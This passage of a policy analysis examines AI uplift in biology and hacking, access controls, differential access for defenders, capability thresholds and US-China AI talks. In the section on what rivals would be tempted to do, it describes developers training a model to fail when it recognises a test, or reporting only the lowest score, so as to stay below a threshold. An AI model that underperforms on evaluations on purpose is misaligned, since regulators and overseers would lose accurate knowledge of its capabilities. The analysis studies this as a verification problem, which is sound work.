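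The other 60 attackers can still use the ordinary model, so its safeguards have to stop them. Some honest people who need the full abilities will never apply, perhaps because the form looks too demanding, and a count of refusals won't include the harm to them.

### What the biology trials found

Access controls prevent more harm if the model would have helped the attacker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help novices, in a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless laboratory virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet.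 The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial approximates what novices could do if those filters failed.

Four people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks and usually got further through the steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

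The trial is weak evidence that giving novices access to models is harmless. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks. Specialists and skilled forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to finish. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating the result as a worst case, because models and users' skill with them were both improving.

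A reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, suggests that the models' own mistakes were part of the problem. It examined participants' notebooks and conversations for one of the tasks. The original trial had counted 56 people in the model group as choosing the right materials, but only 29 went into their final attempt with both the right materials and the right method. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, compared with 21% if the 12 are divided by all 56. Lack of manual skill therefore explains less of the failure than it first seemed to. However, the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, which would make 41% too optimistic for the others.

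Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They did not test novices in a laboratory again with the newer models, so it is still unknown how much more novices would achieve. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 include predicting the outcomes of unpublished experiments and running a simulated laboratory workflow. These tests measure the model's ability rather than what a novice could do with it.

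Models helped much more clearly on written and computer-based problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The study was small, with 10 people in one group and 47 in the other. *Novice Uplift?*, a critique of the study, points out that accuracy rose from 5% to 17%, so novices with models were still wrong about five times out of six.

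Zhang and colleagues also found that almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, a result that may matter more for access controls. These were participants' own judgments, and the models dated from 2025. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on British government testing, has since found that safeguards on some leading models have become harder to defeat but remain imperfect.

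Another objection is that novices are the wrong people to study. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that help for experts matters more than help for novices and will come first. If so, a trusted-access programme would have to rely on monitoring to catch a dangerous expert, because its vetting is designed to admit applicants such as trained biologists with institutional addresses.

### Attacks in late 2026

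On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. The agency said attackers were combining widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). An API reseller sells other people access to a developer's programming interface. The software was faster, cheaper and more persistent than a human attacker, but the weaknesses it exploited were not new. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen.

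The FBI notice *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), dated 5 December, says that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting organisations around the world, including governments and law enforcement, since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) adds that CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

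Much of this activity used Artex, an open-source program written for authorised security testing. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), attackers were abusing it within weeks of its release in July, and it disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. Researchers later counted 8,427 exposed control panels for the program, about 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to honest testers, but withdrawing the program from its main public source did not stop it from spreading.

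Critics can fairly say that these attackers did turn to other models. The attacks with open models came soon after such models had become much better at hacking. But supporters can read the same reports as a sign that restrictions worked, because attackers had to use cheaper models and old weaknesses instead of using the best models to find new weaknesses. The reports can't settle which reading is right because they don't show how many attacks used each kind of model, or what the attackers would have done with unrestricted access to a better one.

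Access controls can fail when access is resold. The reseller may have passed an identity check, or stolen an account from someone who did, while the real user remains unknown. Developers could make resale harder with security keys, limits on shared accounts and monitoring for unusual patterns of use, but none of these measures would affect an attack with a downloaded model.

The cause of the rise since September is also hard to infer from its timing, because Artex appeared in July and GLM-5.3 in August. The rise could reflect better software, better models or both, and agencies may have become better at recognising AI-assisted attacks.

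### Giving defenders the capability first

Even if controls cannot keep attackers out forever, they may still help if defenders use the delay well. This is the idea behind "differential access", which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, set out in 2025. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* recommends that developers choose between three approaches according to how dangerous a model's cyber capabilities are:

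- Under "promote access", they spread low-risk capabilities as widely as possible.
- Under "manage access", they control who gets medium-risk capabilities and favour certain defenders.
- Under "deny by default", they give high-risk capabilities to only a few selected defenders.

Even under the strictest approach, IAPS wants developers to give defenders an advantage. Withholding a model from everyone would not do this, because attackers might get an equivalent elsewhere while defenders had nothing. The 2025 report also proposed small coalitions of important software suppliers that would use AI to test and repair their own code, much as Anthropic's Project Glasswing later did.

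Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), who helped develop the idea of giving defenders early access to models, argue in *Beyond Glasswing* that early access alone achieves little. Someone also has to decide which defenders need help first, turn the model into tools they can use, and get those tools to hospitals and utilities with few security staff. They want governments to fund this work because they consider the market for such customers small and fragmented. They accept that restricting access delays useful innovations, makes developers' claims harder to check, and divides organisations into those with the best models and those without.

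IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* notes that developer-led programmes are also limited because companies design them without a full view of the threats. Government intelligence might help a developer decide which defenders to favour. It might also help with the base-rate problem by identifying malicious actors whose applications look ordinary.

Differential access works only if defenders install fixes before attackers can exploit the flaws. Suppose a model finds a flaw on the first day, the software's maintainers release a fix two weeks later, and attackers get an equivalent model after five months. Users then have about 136 days to install the fix. If half of the remaining users install it every 30 days, about 4% are still exposed when attackers get their model. If half install it every 90 days, about 35% are still exposed. The slower rate is more likely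 for hospital equipment that staff have to take offline to update it.

Defenders' head start can also end early if attackers build an exploit from the published fix, as Epoch AI's researchers did with Firefox. If attackers need a day to do this, and it takes 30 days for half of users to install the fix, about 98% of users are still exposed when the exploit is ready. Differential access does not help much with such flaws once attackers have a model good enough to build exploits from fixes, even if defenders have a better one.

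Evidence on patching speed is mixed. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in one month. When the NCSC's chief gave these figures on 3 November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. But the figures count fixes that developers released and do not show how many users installed them or how quickly. Glasswing's early results also showed that volunteers could deal only slowly with a large number of reports.

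Human checking also slows defenders down. *When AI leaves the lab* describes British government teams that used frontier models to look for flaws in public code. One team built a chain of six AI stages that checked each other's findings, but a person still read every line and dealt with the false alarms. An attacker can skip most of that work, because a failed exploit has little consequence, while a bad patch can take a hospital's systems down. According to Martin's November article on AI-driven attacks, the NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to favour attackers for now because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

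On 1 December the NCSC called for faster action in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute. It advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Exposing fewer systems also protects against flaws nobody has found yet.

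### Data that could settle the dispute

The most useful missing data are probably incident reports that name the model and how the attacker got access to it. The policy response would depend on the route:

| How the attacker got the model | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Downloaded an open model | Tighter vetting of closed models would not have stopped the attack |
| Bought or stole access | Developers need better checks on who is using an account |
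| Used an ordinary account | Safeguards and monitoring failed |
| Used a vetted account | Screening admitted the wrong person, or monitoring failed |

Victims often can't report which model an attacker used, because they see only the attacker's traffic. In the case Uren describes, investigators knew which models the hacker had used because they obtained his working files. Developers could help by matching their logs to known attacks. Incident reports would still not include people the controls deterred, so a low number of attacks through vetted accounts would not by itself prove that vetting worked.

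Refusal and appeal rates would help show how often access controls block legitimate users. If a developer refused 2,000 applicants, 600 appealed and 450 won, at least 22.5% of the refusals were wrong by the developer's own standard. The real share could be higher, since some legitimate applicants don't appeal. To measure how many attackers get through, a developer could have testers apply with false credentials. About 60 of these applications in a row would have to be rejected to rule out a 5% success rate.

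Trials also need skilled users, who may gain most from a model and are the most likely to pass vetting. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a hacking trial with a useful design. Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND gave AI tools to half of the 157 participants and compared people in different skill tiers, though the trial focused on lower-skilled attackers. A similar trial could include experienced security testers, and a biology trial could include trained laboratory staff working on harmless tasks.

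Skilled participants would also make a trial easier to interpret. With the low success rate that Hong and colleagues saw, researchers would need roughly 320 novices in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. If half of skilled participants succeeded without a model and 70% succeeded with one, about 90 in each group would be enough. However, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, warns that such studies can take months to plan and run, by which time developers may have released a stronger model.

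## Whether a measurement can trigger rules on access across borders

Suppose the United States and China agreed that only vetted users should have models that are very good at hacking. Before they could apply the rule to an actual model, they would have to settle seven things:

- a metric that both accept as a measure of the danger
- a threshold on that metric
- a tester whose results both will believe
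- a date of testing, such as before release or every six months
- a consequence, here that only vetted users get the model
- an appeal for a developer that disputes the result
- a way to revise all of this as models and tests change

The American directive of June 2026 had a consequence but very few of the other items on this list. The threshold in Trump's June order is classified, so another state could not adopt it.

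### Two triggers already in use

In their safety frameworks, leading developers describe dangerous levels of capability in advance and promise precautions at each level. For example, when OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for hacking, it delayed parts of the release and restricted the model's hacking abilities, which presumably cost it some sales.

The European Union has a similar trigger in the safety chapter of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Companies can voluntarily sign the code as a way to meet the AI Act's duties for the most advanced models, as its drafters explain on artificialintelligenceact.eu. For each systemic risk, a signatory defines tiers and compares its model with them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the tiers must be measurable, based on capabilities and set in advance, so a company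 can't loosen them just before a release. But the company chooses how much risk is acceptable.

The main assessment comes just before release. According to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, the company must quantify a safety margin that allows for gaps in its evaluations and the chance that someone bypasses its safeguards. It must also send the AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market. BCLP, another law firm, lists staged access among the code's suggested precautions, so a high score can lead to a narrower release in Europe too. Signatories also promise to decide on the same basis whether to keep developing or using a model, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

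| | OpenAI's decision on Astra | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Hacking ability, as OpenAI assesses it | Capabilities that the company selects |
| Threshold | "Critical" level in OpenAI's framework | Tiers that the company sets in advance |
| Tester | OpenAI, with a voluntary government review | The company, with some access for independent evaluators |
| Date | Before release | Before release, with lighter checks throughout the model's life |
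| Consequence | Delay, stronger safeguards, selected users | No release until every systemic risk is acceptable |
| Appeal | None outside the company | None in the code, but courts can review the Commission's fines |
| Revision | OpenAI can rewrite its framework | Review at least every 12 months |

Neither trigger would work between rival states in its present form, because each company picks its own threshold. Two companies with equally capable models could define their tiers differently, and one could release a model that the other would have to hold back. The AI Office can at least read the reports, ask questions and run its own evaluation, but the Chinese government has no such power over OpenAI, and the American government has none over Moonshot.

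### A score close to the threshold

States that agreed on a common threshold would still have to decide how sure they must be before acting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 150 on a capability index, and that a model scores 147 with a standard error of 3. (The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one.) If errors follow a bell curve and the testers know nothing else about the model, the chance that its true score is above 150 is

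P = 1 − Φ((150 − 147) / 3) = 1 − Φ(1) ≈ 16%

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard errors.

Whether 16% is enough depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let E be the cost of restricting a model that is really below the threshold (acting too early), and L the cost of leaving a model above it unrestricted (acting too late). Restricting is the better bet if

P × L > (1 − P) × E

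which at 16% means that L must be more than 5.3 times E.

Restricting a useful model too early keeps it from defenders, researchers and paying customers, but a government can lift the restriction once further tests clear the model. The harm from acting too late can be permanent, since nobody can recall published weights. A government that thinks acting too late is 20 times as harmful as acting too early should act when the chance that the model is dangerous reaches about 5%, which corresponds to a score of 145. One that thinks the two are equally harmful should wait for a score of 150. If scores rise 15 points a year, the second government would act four months after the first. Governments could accept the same test and result and still disagree about what to do, because a country racing for the lead will see more harm in acting early than a country with no frontier developer.

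They also need to agree on how often to test. If scores rise 15 points a year, a little faster than the gains Ivanov measured among open reasoning models, they will move 7.5 points between six-monthly reviews. A developer whose best model scored 147 on 1 January would expect its top score to pass the threshold of 150 in mid-March and reach 154.5 by the July review, about three and a half months later.

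To be 95% sure that no model crosses between reviews, the states would have to restrict models at a lower score, and so before they become dangerous:

| Interval between reviews | Standard error of 3 | Standard error of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | Act at 137.6, 10 months early | Act at 140.0, 8 months early |
| One month | Act at 143.8, 5 months early | Act at 146.3, 3 months early |

In this example, testing more often helps more than testing more accurately. But monthly tests would probably require a permanent team inside each company, which would be hard for a rival state to accept.

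Two honest testers can still disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold. If a model's true score is 149, and an American and a Chinese institute each measure it with a standard error of 3, their results will fall on opposite sides of the threshold about 47% of the time. Averaging the results would reduce the standard error to about 2.1, provided that their errors are independent.

Real measurements can be much less precise. METR's October estimate for Anthropic had an interval that extended well above and below the company's threshold.

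Such errors would do less harm if the consequences grew gradually with the score. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the government measure capabilities on an index that includes some private tests, to make it harder to game, and use the results to adjust how companies must divide their compute. A three-point error would then shift the division slightly instead of deciding whether a company may release its model.

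### What rivals would be tempted to do

These calculations assume honest developers. A developer that wants to stay below the threshold could, for example, run its model on several versions of the test and report only the lowest score. A model with a true score of 152 has a 25% chance of scoring below 150 on a single test with a standard error of 3, but a 77% chance of doing so at least once on five versions with independent errors. The testers could prevent this by registering every test in advance and publishing all the results.

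A developer could also make its model underperform on the test, by giving it poor tools and little time or by training it to fail when it recognises the test. Commercial pressure partly discourages this, because a company that markets its model to security firms as the best in the world at hacking would struggle to justify reporting mediocre results to inspectors.

That check disappears if the model has no customers, so a rule about release would give developers a reason to keep their strongest models unreleased. A company could report every public model truthfully while using a better one for its own research and lending it to its government's hackers. The rival government would suspect this even if it were not happening, because it could not tell from outside.

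Governments may not want to report their own companies. After the November summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against the use of "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An official who believes that will be reluctant to report that an American model has crossed a threshold. China's motives are also mixed. A contributor to the Stanford forum DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* thought that China had a real incentive to support common practices on misuse, cyber escalation and crisis communication, but also saw AI agents as a chance to leapfrog its rivals.

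The gain from cheating depends on how long it goes unnoticed. If inspectors take four months to find a hidden programme, the cheater gains 5 points on a rival that stopped at the threshold. States could perhaps tolerate that under a rule about who may use a model, but would find it much harder under a limit on development, where a few months might decide who first automates AI research.

### What inspectors could and could not check

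Chips are probably the easiest thing to verify, because tens of thousands of them need a large building and a lot of electricity. Inspectors could count the chips in declared data centres and compare the total with manufacturers' sales.

But American sales records are becoming a worse guide to China's total computing power. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip it can buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own. Chinese companies can also rent computing power in other countries, a practice the US Commerce Department moved to restrict just before the November summit, AsiaOne reports. A proper count would have to include chips made in Chinese factories and those rented in third countries.

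Audited records, as in the scheme for disclosing compute, could show what the chips were doing. Lifland and colleagues suggest also requiring companies to publish the code and outputs from all the compute they assign to safety research, with limited exceptions. This would require less trust in auditors, because anyone, including a rival government, could look for capability research disguised as safety research. Publication would not reveal work on undeclared chips.

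A neutral party could test the models that each country submits. No existing body is well placed to do this, because the UN's scientific panel does not test models and China does not belong to the network of testing institutes. The tester could bring secret questions to the developer's site and use a setup that hides the questions from the developer and the weights from the tester, so the weights would not need to leave the site.

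No inspector could confirm that a country had submitted its best model. The nuclear arms treaties of the 1970s relied on each side counting the other's missile silos from satellites, but the weights of Kimi K3 would fit on one large hard drive. A better training method is even easier to hide, since a few researchers can keep it to themselves. Whistleblowers and spies would expose some hidden models and methods, though a government may not want to reveal how it found out.

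Verification could therefore work fairly well for a rule about declared data centres and released models, but it would work badly for a promise about secret models, which is the promise each side would most want from the other.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The official record of the talks is short. In May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that Trump and Xi had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Teams from the two countries discussed AI in September during trade consultations (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026).

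Xi then visited Washington, where he told Trump that the two sides could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to the Chinese account in Stan (2026), *‘Always under human control’*. Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China held the same position, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

Both governments nevertheless announced the AI dialogue and the incident channel at the end of the visit. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists them together as item seven of eight. The dialogue is meant to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and the American wording quoted by ChinaTechNews is almost identical. China scheduled the next exchange "in November", while the White House scheduled it "by November". According to CBS News' *Trump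 and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence", which does not appear in the Chinese list.

Two days later a reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun whether this dialogue would be enough to govern AI globally. Guo replied that China wanted the UN to be the main channel and was willing to keep talking with the United States (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). By 2 October Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

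The two accounts differ much more about the November summit in Shenzhen. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without defining them. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, reports an agreement on minimum guardrails but does not describe them. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention guardrails, the dialogue or the incident channel. It reports Xi's call for closer coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but attributes no statement about AI to Trump.

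Bessent gave a third version the next day. He first told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A drone that chose a minor target by itself would break the first rule but might not break the second. The Chinese account mentions neither rule. A week later, neither side had explained how the arrangement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

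None of these statements specifies a metric, a threshold or who would do the testing. The incident channel is the closest thing to a trigger, because an incident should lead to a message, but the September announcements do not define an incident. Still, a duty to notify can work well with poor measurements, because a false alarm leads only to a phone call. If a missed warning would do 1,000 times as much harm as a needless one, the formula above justifies sending a message at a probability of 0.1%, or at a score of about 141 in the invented example.

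Talks may also be worth having even without an agreement. Former American officials said in July that talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Beijing presumably learns the same about the United States. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Starting at home or waiting for an agreement

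In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. The AI Futures Project had just published Plan A, in which international coordination comes before serious domestic regulation. In August, Lifland and colleagues at the project argued that it may be better to start with domestic regulation and expand internationally later.

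They first argue that the US government could make American companies pace development now, with little preparation and without waiting for Beijing. They also argue that domestic pacing would slow China, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to distill and Chinese spies would find worse algorithms and weights to steal.

They describe four options, which they call tentative, roughly in order of difficulty. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. The next would let companies resume research but require them to use, for example, at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for published safety work, leaving 5% for everything else. Instead of those quotas, companies could be allowed to use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

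The last option is to limit risk itself, for example to less than 1% existential risk a month, as estimated by independent assessors. A company that stayed at exactly 1% would accumulate about 11% risk over a year. Lifland and colleagues consider this the best regime if a government does it well, because a company with a safer method could move faster. But they acknowledge that risk estimates are subjective, which makes it easier for an incompetent or malicious government to misapply the limit. This option would also be the hardest to extend to China, since each country would have to trust the other's assessors on a number that nobody can check.

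The case for insisting on an international agreement starts from the small American lead. Suppose Chinese developers are 7.5 points behind when American companies stop. If they keep gaining 15 points a year, they would catch up in six months, or in a year if half of their progress had depended on American models and methods. Either way, the US government would soon be under great pressure to let its companies resume.

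A domestic rule on access has the same weakness, since Moonshot's open model caught up with Mythos 5 on some hacking tests within five months. If the United States acted alone, it could also weaken its negotiating position, because China would already benefit from the American slowdown and have less reason to give anything in exchange.

These objections apply much more to a pause than to measurement. If American companies kept audited records and let outsiders test their internal models, they would lose little of their lead, and negotiators could offer Beijing a method already tried. A domestic system would also show how large the measurement errors are in practice, which two governments would want to know before letting a score decide anything important. Lifland and colleagues themselves want to move to international pacing if it is feasible, "the earlier the better", so the disagreement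 is partly about which steps come first.

The case for a domestic pause depends on how much Chinese progress comes from American work. A pause could gain years if most of it does, but only months if very little does.
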